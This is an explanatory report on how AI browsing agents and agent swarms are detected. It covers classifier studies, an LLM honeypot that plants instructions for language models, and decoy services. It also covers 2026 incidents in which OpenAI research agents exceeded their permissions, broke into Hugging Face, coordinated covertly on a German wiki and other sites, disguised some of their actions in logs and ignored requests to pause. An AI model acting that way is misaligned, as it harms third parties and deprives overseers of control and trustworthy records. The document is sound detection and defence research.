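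The page can also collect a browser fingerprint, a list of properties such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts. These properties describe the browser and the computer, not what the visitor does.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in *FP-Agent*. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and reading a forum discussion and posting a summary. They recorded 1,000 visits by each of seven browsing agents and 546 by 56 students. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Every visitor received a private copy of the site, so the researchers knew who had made each visit.

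The team trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The classifier assigned each recording one of eight labels, one for each agent and one for people.

| Features | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint (418 features) | 0.822 |
| Behaviour (50 features) | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 |

Browser fingerprints did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same fingerprint on a Mac. These agents work in a browser on the user's own computer, so the fingerprint mostly described the computer. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice.

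Behaviour was much more distinctive. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text into forms, and Claude normally filled in the fields without pressing any keys. The other agents typed, as did Claude when instructed to in the forum task, but none of them typed like a person.

| Visitor | Average time between keys | Average time a key stays down |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
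| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

People's keystroke timing also varied far more than the agents' did. People moved the pointer across the page, while the agents jumped straight to the target and clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went directly to the right part of the page, and others moved down in stages, probably because they needed a new screenshot after each move.

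Many of these habits come from the harness, not from the model's choices. Skyvern's source code, for example, sets a gap of 10 ms between keys, close to the measured 9.5 ms. For longer texts, it inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types the rest.

### How far the results carry over

The near-perfect score depends on training and testing the classifier on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. Adding browser fingerprints kept the score between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier also can't identify an unfamiliar agent as new, because it always assigns one of its eight labels.

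To respond during a visit, a website must detect an agent quickly. The combined classifier reached its best performance after about a minute of activity, but the one based on behaviour alone needed about three. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a website that relied only on behaviour might not get its most reliable result until the visit was ending.

The team also tested the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks, whereas FP-Agent recognised all seven. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself.

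The comparison favoured FP-Agent, because Wang and colleagues had trained it on those seven agents and that website, whereas Cloudflare's controls have to work on any site. Cloudflare's free controls are also mainly for crawlers and AI assistants that fetch pages. The result is good evidence that a website owner can't rely on the free controls to stop browsing agents, but it doesn't show how well Cloudflare's paid products work.

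People sometimes behave like the agents in this study. They paste addresses into forms, let password managers fill in fields, and tap phone screens, which leaves no mouse path. A detector would have to learn these habits from a wider group than 56 students. The study included no ordinary scripts, so it did not test whether its classifier could tell a script from an agent.

### Is it the agent or the browser automation?

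Many bot detectors have only two labels, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors classify agents. They trained four classifiers to separate people from bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude had operated a Chrome browser through Playwright. Playwright lets software control a browser, and developers also use it to test websites.

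| Classifier | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network for data in tables | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another | 0% |

The team then added a third label for agents and trained new classifiers of three types, using ten random splits of the data for each type. The F1 score for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs.

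Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the two-label detectors failed because they had no label for agents. But the new classifiers had also trained on about 700 agent sessions, while the old ones had trained on none, so the experiment changed both the labels and the training data. As the team acknowledges, a two-label detector could learn to classify agents as bots if its training data labelled them that way. It still couldn't distinguish them from other bots, which a website might want to do if it welcomes shopping agents but blocks scrapers.

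Choudhary and colleagues state that the signal behind the perfect score comes from browser automation and is not evidence of an agent's reasoning. A physical mouse sends a stream of movements before a click and a series of wheel movements during a scroll. Playwright can click or scroll without these movements, and the classifiers recognised the agents by their absence.

The team had expected a different sign, the agent's rhythm of pauses and bursts of action, and had designed four features to capture it. They then removed features one at a time to find out which ones the classifier needed. They could remove all four rhythm features without the classifier missing an agent. The last two features left were the rate of mouse movements and the variation in click duration. With only these, the classifier still identified every agent session and didn't mistake any other session for an agent, although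 it confused people with bots more often.

Choudhary and colleagues call XGBoost's success in the first experiment brittle because the classifier relied on missing mouse and scroll events rather than on anything specific to agents. The three-label classifiers relied on much the same missing events.

Suppose a company uses a fixed Playwright script, with no model involved, to check every night that its order form works. The script fills in the same fields and clicks the same button each time. It would probably lack the same mouse movements that Claude's sessions lacked. The study can't show whether its classifiers would separate the two, because its 5,000 bot samples were synthetic, generated from statistical descriptions of bots instead of recorded from real scripts. Of the four questions in the first section, the perfect score is therefore mostly evidence about whether the activity is automated,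 not whether a model chooses the steps.

The human and agent data also came from different tasks. People solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while Claude filled in forms, read articles and logged in to accounts. When Choudhary and colleagues removed the features that depended most on the task, the F1 score for agents remained 1.000, so the task probably doesn't explain the score. But the human recordings came from a separate project, and differences in recording methods could have helped the classifiers. All the agent sessions used one model and one automation tool.

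The study also shows why the number of agents caught is not enough to judge a detector. A classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its precision was 0.33 on a test set with equal numbers of people, bots and agents.

### Pages that reveal how a visitor reads

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared agents with real crawlers as well as people. They recorded six agents and three crawlers (Nutch, Heritrix and Scrapy) on a website that logged network connections and behaviour on the page.

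Some of the pages revealed differences in how visitors read them. Some agents work mainly from screenshots, while others read the page's code. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, but an agent that read the code might find the button without moving the pointer there. A quiz had answer buttons whose hidden labels didn't match the visible text, so a visitor's choice could reveal which it had read. On another page, a confirmation appeared 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click, which showed whether the visitor waited for it.

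A decision tree that used four features identified every type of visitor correctly. Its F1 score was already above 0.6 after three requests, mainly because of network features such as inconsistent details in the requests, but verdicts that early would still contain many mistakes.

Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, yet the classifier could tell them apart, so the differences must come from their harnesses or browsers. This supports Choudhary and colleagues' view that a website mostly detects the software a model acts through.

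Kang and colleagues' comparison is broader than FP-Agent's because it includes crawlers, but crawlers mainly collect pages, so they are a fairly easy test. A script that controls a real browser and completes the same forms would be harder to distinguish from an agent, and a perfect score against three crawlers doesn't show that the classifier could tell such a script from an agent.

### Pauses between mouse movements

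Some websites collect only a few mouse events from each visitor. In a 2026 study, Akamai, another company that delivers and protects websites, trained a model to work with these short records. The model is a transformer, the design behind language models, and it treats mouse events somewhat like words in a sentence. A single event carries little information, but the order of several events and the pauses between them carry more.

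The agents' sequences were short and direct, with movement to a target followed by a click. They often had gaps of 2 to 3 seconds without mouse activity, which Akamai attributes to the agent "thinking" between actions. People's sequences contained more wandering and backtracking.

The people whom the model misclassified as agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave, as someone checking a restaurant's opening hours might. Akamai considers these borderline cases and expects more training and additional timing features to help. But a visitor who leaves after one click gives the website very little data to analyse, and it can't wait for more.

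The pauses Akamai describes are compatible with the finding that Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers could work without rhythm features. Agents may well pause while a model chooses the next action, even if missing mouse movements are enough to identify them in one dataset. Pauses also don't reliably separate agents from scripts, because a programmer can make a script wait two seconds between clicks so each page has time to load.

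### Text that only a language model would act on

Active tests can separate agents from scripts more directly, because they can require a visitor to understand language. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) used such a test to look for AI agents among the people and programs that try to break into servers. A honeypot is a decoy that looks vulnerable and records whoever attacks it. Theirs imitated a server that accepts commands over SSH, a common way to control a computer remotely, and applied a two-part test.

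1. The server displays text addressed to a language model, for example in its welcome message or in the output of a command. The text asks for a specific response, such as a command that includes the name of the first US president. An ordinary script is unlikely to respond because it doesn't understand the request.
2. If the attacker gives the right response, the system checks how quickly it came. A person can also understand the text but needs time to read it and type.

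Reworr and Volkov chose the time limit by testing their own GPT-4o agents, which typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds. Most ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in less than 1.7 seconds, so speed alone would have flagged most of them as AI agents. The text test is meant to exclude these scripts, and the speed test is meant to exclude people.

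In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and found eight potential AI agents, Reworr and Volkov's term for attackers that pass the text test. One of them replied with a median delay of 1.7 seconds and passed both parts. In another session, the attacker followed the planted instructions, but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think the attacker was probably a person, though they can't rule out a slow agent.

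The latest counts found on Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, date from December 2025. By then the honeypot had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen passed the text test, and three of those also passed the speed test and counted as "confirmed" agents. The 14 interactions came from only seven internet addresses, including eight from just two addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

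Less than one interaction in a million passed the text test, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how common AI attackers are. Some of the 14 may have been people, and the count misses any agent that ignored the planted text. Nobody knows what the millions of other attackers were, so the honeypot's true and false positive rates are unknown. Even "confirmed" means only that an attacker passed both parts of the test.

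The text test has probably become less sensitive as well. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that includes one of the honeypot's creators, found planted instructions generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. Developers now train models to resist such instructions, and an agent that notices one may recognise the trap. If such a honeypot records no AI agents today, some may still have visited and ignored its text.

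Few other measurements are available. In a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe knowledge of these agents' signatures as "almost entirely lacking". They recommend that organisations with honeypots start collecting data on agents.

### Tests that form part of the task

Pasquini and colleagues developed active tests that don't depend on an agent obeying planted instructions. Their decoy services offer something an attacker wants, such as login details for other systems, but only after a few steps. One service requires a written record of the planned change, as many companies do before staff alter an important system. The agent writes the record to get the login details, which gives the defender a sample of its writing.

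A classifier then compares the sample with text from known models.

1. It breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters and gives more weight to fragments that are rare in general.
2. It averages the results for everything the visitor wrote, which produces a profile.
3. It chooses the known model whose average profile is most similar.

The service also asks which model the visitor uses. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often that of a retired model, but most also gave the right one at some point. The system uses the first plausible name, or relies on the writing if there isn't one. It identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became much less useful, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

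Other tests identify the harness. A service can leave a request unanswered and measure how long the visitor waits, because harnesses have different time limits for commands. It can also check whether requests overlap, since some harnesses run several tool calls at once and others run them one at a time. In an experiment with four harnesses, these and similar tests identified the correct one in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing.

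These figures measure how well the system tells known agents apart, not how well it tells an agent from a person, who could write the same record. The overlap test is also a limited sign of orchestration, because a single agent's harness can run tool calls in parallel without subagents.

The writing test might help a server detect model switching, which a website normally can't see. If one visitor's records matched two different models, the agent might have switched between them. But each run in the experiment used a single model, so the results don't show how well this would work.

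### Fast at a keyboard, slow with a mouse

The timing results seem to conflict. Agents replied faster than people on a command line and typed faster in a form, but they left long gaps between mouse events.

| Timing measured | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to text on a command line (Reworr and Volkov) | Typically within 1.7 seconds | Several seconds |
| Gap between keys in a form (Wang and colleagues) | 0.6 to 9.5 ms on average | About 120 ms on average |
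| Gap between mouse events (Akamai) | Often 2 to 3 seconds | Usually shorter, because the pointer keeps moving |

Each row measures something different. On the command line, the measured delay includes all the time a person spends reading, thinking and typing. In a browser, people often move the mouse while they read, so the record contains events even before they decide what to do next. An agent leaves no mouse events while it waits for its model. When an agent types, the time between keys usually doesn't include a call to the model, because the model has already supplied the text and the harness only has to enter it.

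A threshold from one setting can therefore misclassify visitors in another. If a website applied the honeypot's 1.7-second limit to the gaps between mouse events, an agent with 2.5-second gaps would look like a person, and someone who moved the mouse continuously would look like an agent. The opposite rule, which treats gaps of more than two seconds as a sign of an agent, would have flagged the human testers on the command line.

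Even in the same setting, a threshold can become outdated. The 1.7-second limit came from agents based on GPT-4o that had short replies to write. A newer model may answer faster or reason for much longer before acting. A slow connection also adds to the delay. An observer would have to measure the threshold again for current models and for the people who use the service.

It also helps to measure the time within an action separately from the time between actions. A gap of a few milliseconds between keystrokes is strong evidence that software is typing, whether or not a model chose the words. A pause of several seconds before the next click could come from a call to a model, a programmed delay in a script, or a person reading. Both measures differ from the regularity over days that researchers measured on Moltbook, which depends on when an agent starts running rather than how quickly it works.

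## How were the agent swarms of 2026 recognised?

Most of the experiments described so far used labelled data, so researchers could check a detector's answers. Nobody had labelled the agent swarms that appeared on the internet in 2026, so investigators had to work out from ordinary records that agents were involved and who was running them. The three main cases are an intrusion at Hugging Face, thousands of edits to a German wiki, and about 30,000 scans on a web security service. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible for the first two, and for an incident that probably overlaps with the third.

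### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed a break-in before it knew that an agent was responsible. The company uses a language model to pick out likely attacks from its daily security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company found the intrusion earlier that week by connecting several signals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to Saturday 11 July, so the agents probably had a day or two before anyone responded. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

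Hugging Face then gave its log of the attacker's actions, more than 17,000 events, to its own analysis agents. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. The disclosure gives no error rate for the triage or the reconstruction.

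Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline. In an accompanying replay, Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. A summary of the timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives 7,677 actions for 11 July and only about 1,130 for each of the two quietest days. Few of these events looked serious individually. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on the need to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems".

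### Why Hugging Face suspected an agent

The disclosure called the attacker an autonomous agent system because it took many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Its control channel also moved by itself between public services, and the software resembled a known type of harness for security research.

The number of actions alone would be a poor reason to attribute the campaign to an agent swarm. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* puts the campaign's length at about 108 hours, which gives an average of 163 actions an hour. An ordinary scanning script can send that many requests in a second.

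The mistakes were more revealing. Elastic, a company that sells security software, lists several that Hugging Face's responders noticed. Each has other possible explanations.

| What responders noticed | Why it suggests an agent | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of actions that had already succeeded, often seconds apart | Parallel workers, or a model that has lost track of its history | A script that retries automatically |
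| Skilled steps followed by malformed or pointless commands | A model that has lost its context | A person using tools that someone else wrote |
| Roundabout routes that no person would choose | A model that tries whatever is available | A poorly designed script |
| Names of test questions in searches | A model that is taking a test | A researcher who is trying out attack tools |
| Large amounts of incoherent text | Errors in a model's output | Corrupted data, or text meant to distract |

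The combination fits an agent better than the alternatives, since a script that makes pointless mistakes wouldn't normally adapt so well to new obstacles. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking. The test names were especially informative only because these agents were taking a test.

Hugging Face still didn't know which model the attacker used or who was running it. Canale and Soulis's detector has a rule that looks for contact with a model followed by shell activity. That rule would not have helped, because the agents called their models from OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face's servers received only the resulting commands.

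An outside researcher could see a little of the operation. SC Media describes two public repositories where the agent had stored files. An automated monitoring system catalogued 544 of those files from a period of less than nine hours. Some were left over from an earlier security test, and one tool searched for the test's name. But the toolkit was much broader than a search for test answers required, and nothing in the files ruled out an attacker with wider aims. An outsider might have guessed what the agent was working on, but the test was public, so anyone could have been running it.

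### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI knew that agents were running, because it had started them. What it failed to recognise was that they were acting outside their permission.

OpenAI's technical report describes several early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the message board. They allowed the test to continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders investigated a second alert and found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline and deployed fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July. The people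 leading the response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

An alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials started the investigation that identified OpenAI's agents as the attacker. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts what happened next, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the attack four days earlier without realising that its own agents were behind it.

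Neither company could have made this connection from its own records. Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had used, and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had found. This is the gap between site and provider that Chocron and colleagues described.

### What the agents' messages showed

Only OpenAI's internal records could show how large the swarm was. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

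These agents were meant to work in isolation, and no coordinating agent had started them, so an observer looking for one parent session with many children would not have found the group. The messages connected the agents, who chose names for themselves, asked each other for help and handed out assignments. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages.

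One of the main organisers, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] (a partly redacted version of the name it had chosen), sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 randomly selected agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. The swarm was closer to a network with one unusually busy member than to a star, in which a coordinator sends all of the assignments.

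The agents had different tasks but a common problem. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also divided the work without instructions from a person. Some looked for weaknesses, others for credentials, and others coordinated. When one asked the rest to wait while it prepared the next step, several did, but some agents ignored requests to pause and disrupted each other's work.

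METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the communication. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, so even a complete log from the harness may need checking against the operating system's records.

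The swarm used at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Different agents ran on different models, which is not the same as one agent switching between models during a task. None of the published accounts of the 2026 swarms uses model switching as a clue.

### Would existing security rules have caught it?

Elastic compared public descriptions of the attack with its products' existing detection rules and found rules for several stages. One group raises an alert when a program that processes data unexpectedly starts a shell. Others detect a program that collects passwords, unusual use of credentials, or a recently created program that contacts an unusual address. All of these rules apply equally to a person, a script or an agent.

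Such rules would plausibly have raised alerts at Hugging Face, but Elastic didn't test them on Hugging Face's logs. It replayed the attack with mock data based on public reports, and it doesn't claim that its rules would cover everything the agents tried. A replay of one attack can't show how often the same rules would flag harmless work. Elastic sells these products, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

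Alerts alone might not have led to a faster response. Hugging Face had signals too, and the hard part was connecting them. Elastic recommends language-model triage to do this. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the techniques were familiar and that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. A defender could therefore have stopped the intrusion by acting quickly on the alerts, without recognising an agent. Recognising the agent mattered more for working out who was responsible.

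### Thousands of notes on a German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May. According to a later post by Willison, a moderator noticed the links on 2 June and removed them as spam. This was reasonable, since ordinary spam programs often post links on neglected wikis.

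The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. That volume was clear evidence of automation, and the text of the edits showed that language models were at work. The agents were answering series of questions, usually five at a time, about facts such as smoking rates in the United States in 1990. They asked each other for answers and pooled their results. One warned the others that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Another posted a technique, and a second agent reported using it 14 minutes later. An observer could measure that delay, like the 20 seconds in the online shop example, because both messages were public.

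The activity nearly stopped on 22 June, with only a few edits after that, on 1 and 2 July. Outsiders recognised it only in late August. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found it while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. Their group, which Fortune (2026) calls the Nightingale collective, published its report at collusion.wiki in early September. The group found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The number of names is not a reliable count of agents, because one agent could have used several.

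### Who was running the wiki agents?

The researchers argued that the agents used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI itself was running them. The second claim is harder to establish, because OpenAI's customers also build agents with its models.

| Evidence | Why it points to OpenAI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents identified themselves | Anyone can choose a name |
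| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service | OpenAI runs models on Azure | Many other companies rent computers there |
| OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually read the same pages within minutes | The agents probably used OpenAI's models | A customer's agents might use the tool too |
| Visits from OpenAI's office addresses began on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day | Staff apparently found the activity and stopped it | Staff could have stopped a customer's agents |
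| The activity lasted six weeks, and the tasks matched no public test the researchers could find | This would be unusual and expensive for an outsider | Another company could have a private test and a large budget |
| The agents tried actions that OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked | Internal agents may run without those safeguards | Safeguards can fail |

Only about half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, according to tbreak. The researchers also identified staff partly by inference. Thirteen of the visiting addresses belonged to blocks registered to OpenAI, and the researchers added 42 more because their browsing patterns were similar.

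The page-fetching tool and the registered office addresses are the strongest evidence, because an outsider can't produce them as easily as a name. Together with the timing of the shutdown, they make OpenAI the most likely operator. Even so, the researchers presented their account as a best guess. They could read only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, and couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

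OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but only after the researchers had published. Its confirmation is better evidence than any of the clues because OpenAI has the agents' internal records. OpenAI's and METR's August reports on the Hugging Face attack do not explicitly mention the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that, as of 10 September, the wiki was the only such site OpenAI had acknowledged, and that the company was promising a framework for disclosing similar events.

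### Searches for other sites

Once the wiki's contents were public, volunteers could search the web for traces of the same agents. Reuters reports that many investigators looked for strings of data that also appeared on the wiki, or for identical or similar usernames, while others looked for the same obscure questions, such as queries about cancer prevalence in Iowa. In some cases, investigators could also trace the posts to Azure addresses.

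A match is stronger evidence when it is less likely to occur by chance. A long string of data that appears on two unrelated sites almost certainly has a common source. A question about cancer in Iowa is weaker evidence because a student could have asked it, as is an Azure address, which could belong to any of thousands of businesses. A matching string from June is good evidence, but if it was posted after the wiki report appeared in September, someone who had read about it could have copied it.

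The volunteers' counts differed. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more websites on 9 September, and a day later Axios reported that a group called Swarmchasers had found at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Everyone Reuters spoke to put the number above ten, but Reuters couldn't verify each claim. Axios noted that most of the finds were only a few posts, much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company.

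A search that starts from DseWiki's strings and questions can find only agents that used the same ones. The number of sites it finds is therefore not an estimate of how many swarms were active.

### Different degrees of confidence

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined a service that scans web addresses for threats and keeps public records of the results. The team, led by the AI research organisation Transluce, collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. Their timeline separates higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence, so readers can use the stronger records without accepting the whole dataset.

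The stronger case begins on 6 March, with a series of requests for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. After each failed attempt, the next used a more elaborate technique. The most elaborate one reappeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, many for the same data sources that the DseWiki agents were using. These requests collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki.

Records from November 2025 show bursts of attempts to retrieve theme park statistics and Thai government data. These attempts involve some of the same sources as the later activity, but the methods are simpler, and Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were responsible. An ordinary data-collection script could also try many addresses in a burst, so the main reason to suspect an agent is that the attempts resemble the later activity.

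The team also found attempted attacks on three data providers. They directly linked the attempts on two providers, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the DseWiki swarm through shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not directly link those on the third, the University of New Mexico's digital library, to the swarm.

On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think this incident probably overlaps with the Australian activity in their data. That supports one of their attributions, but most of the 30,000 scans have no such confirmation.

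### How long recognition took

| Case | First known activity | First noticed by outsiders | Recognised as agents by outsiders | Linked to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Week of 13 July | By 16 July | 20 July |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 2 June, as spam | Late August | Early September |
| urlquery.net | 6 March, possibly November 2025 | By 23 September | By 23 September | 23 September, in part |

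The Hugging Face attack was recognised fastest. The attackers were breaking into servers that a security team was watching, and the attack was linked to OpenAI 11 days after the first known action. The other two cases took more than three months and more than six months to recognise, although their records were public. A moderator on the wiki had no reason to look for anything more unusual than spam, and a scanning service receives strange addresses all the time.

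### Which clues might reveal other swarms?

In November, Fetterman (2026) reviewed the OpenAI swarm for Cisco's security research group, Talos, looking for behaviour that might also appear in deliberate attacks. The review, *The Great Escape*, highlights activity that alternates between bursts and pauses, names that agents give to themselves or their work, and the division of work among agents.

The agent loop causes the bursts and pauses, so agents would find them hard to avoid completely. But timing can mislead, as the programmed delays in ordinary scripts and the conflicting studies of Moltbook showed.

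Labels can reveal how agents have divided a task. On DseWiki, one agent stored parts of an education dataset on pages whose names shared a long prefix and ended in Map0, Map1, Map2 and Map3. Anyone who saw two of these pages could guess that others existed. But ordinary programs also number their files, so the numbering is stronger evidence of divided work than of a language model.

Much of the swarm's activity was public, but Fetterman overstates this by calling it "fully traceable through public records". Some deleted wiki pages are unrecoverable, Cable and colleagues could not see private scans, and METR needed internal records to count the agents at Hugging Face. Fetterman explains that so much was public because the agents worked under restrictions that led them to use public websites for storage and communication. Purpose-built attack frameworks, such as ARTEX, largely rely on their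 own infrastructure and leave fewer public traces.

The clues therefore differ in how useful they would be against a swarm whose operator wanted to hide it.

| Clue | Why it appeared in 2026 | Likely to appear in a hidden swarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of actions separated by pauses | The agents waited for their models | Yes |
| New approaches that suit each failure | The models chose the steps | Yes, but usually visible only to the target |
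| Repeated successes and pointless commands | The agents lost track of their work | Probably, though less often as models improve |
| One agent's use of another's finding | The agents shared results | Yes, but outsiders may not see the messages |
| Names that mention OpenAI | The agents identified themselves | No |
| Readable notes on public websites | The agents lacked a private channel | Probably not |
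| Test names and obscure questions | The agents had unusual tasks | Only if the tasks are equally distinctive |

The clues in the first four rows could help a target recognise agents, but are little help in identifying who runs them. Investigators linked the 2026 swarms to OpenAI mainly through names, internet addresses, shared credentials and distinctive tasks. Without such evidence, they would probably need a model provider to search its own records, as OpenAI did when it investigated the alert of 19 July.

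## How often would ordinary software be flagged by mistake?

Even an accurate detector will flag mostly ordinary software if agents are rare enough. Suppose undeclared autonomous agents run in 100 of 1,000,000 sessions, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 95 agent sessions and mistakenly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Its precision is 95/10,094, or about 0.94%. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to review them all.

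If π is the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When agents are rare, F affects precision far more than T does. A detector that caught all 100 agents but had a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.99%. If it caught 95 but had a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alerts, and its precision would be about 49%.

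The same detector also does better where agents are more common. The table keeps the original rates of 95% and 1%.

| Agents among 1,000,000 sessions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The base rate depends on what the observer is looking for. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) classified 53% of the web traffic that the company observed in 2025 as automated. If a website's operator were looking for any kind of automation, the base rate would therefore be close to the bottom row. For the same visitors, it could be close to the top row if the operator were looking only for undeclared agents.

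### A lesson from intrusion detection

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied it to systems that look for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging a positive result. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

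Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises one false alarm a day on average. If it catches both intrusions, two of its three alarms are correct. If it catches 70% of intrusions, about 58% of its alarms are correct. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are correct. Several of the published detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the required 1 in 100,000.

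These calculations depend on the unit the detector classifies. A 1% false positive rate per request can produce far more false alerts than 1% per visit, because one visit may involve hundreds of requests. A company that scanned 1,000 laptops every hour of an eight-hour day would run 8,000 scans, and a 1% false positive rate per scan would produce 80 false alerts a day.

Axelsson also worried about the people who have to respond to alarms. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, and so could only guess at exactly how many false alarms a security analyst would tolerate.

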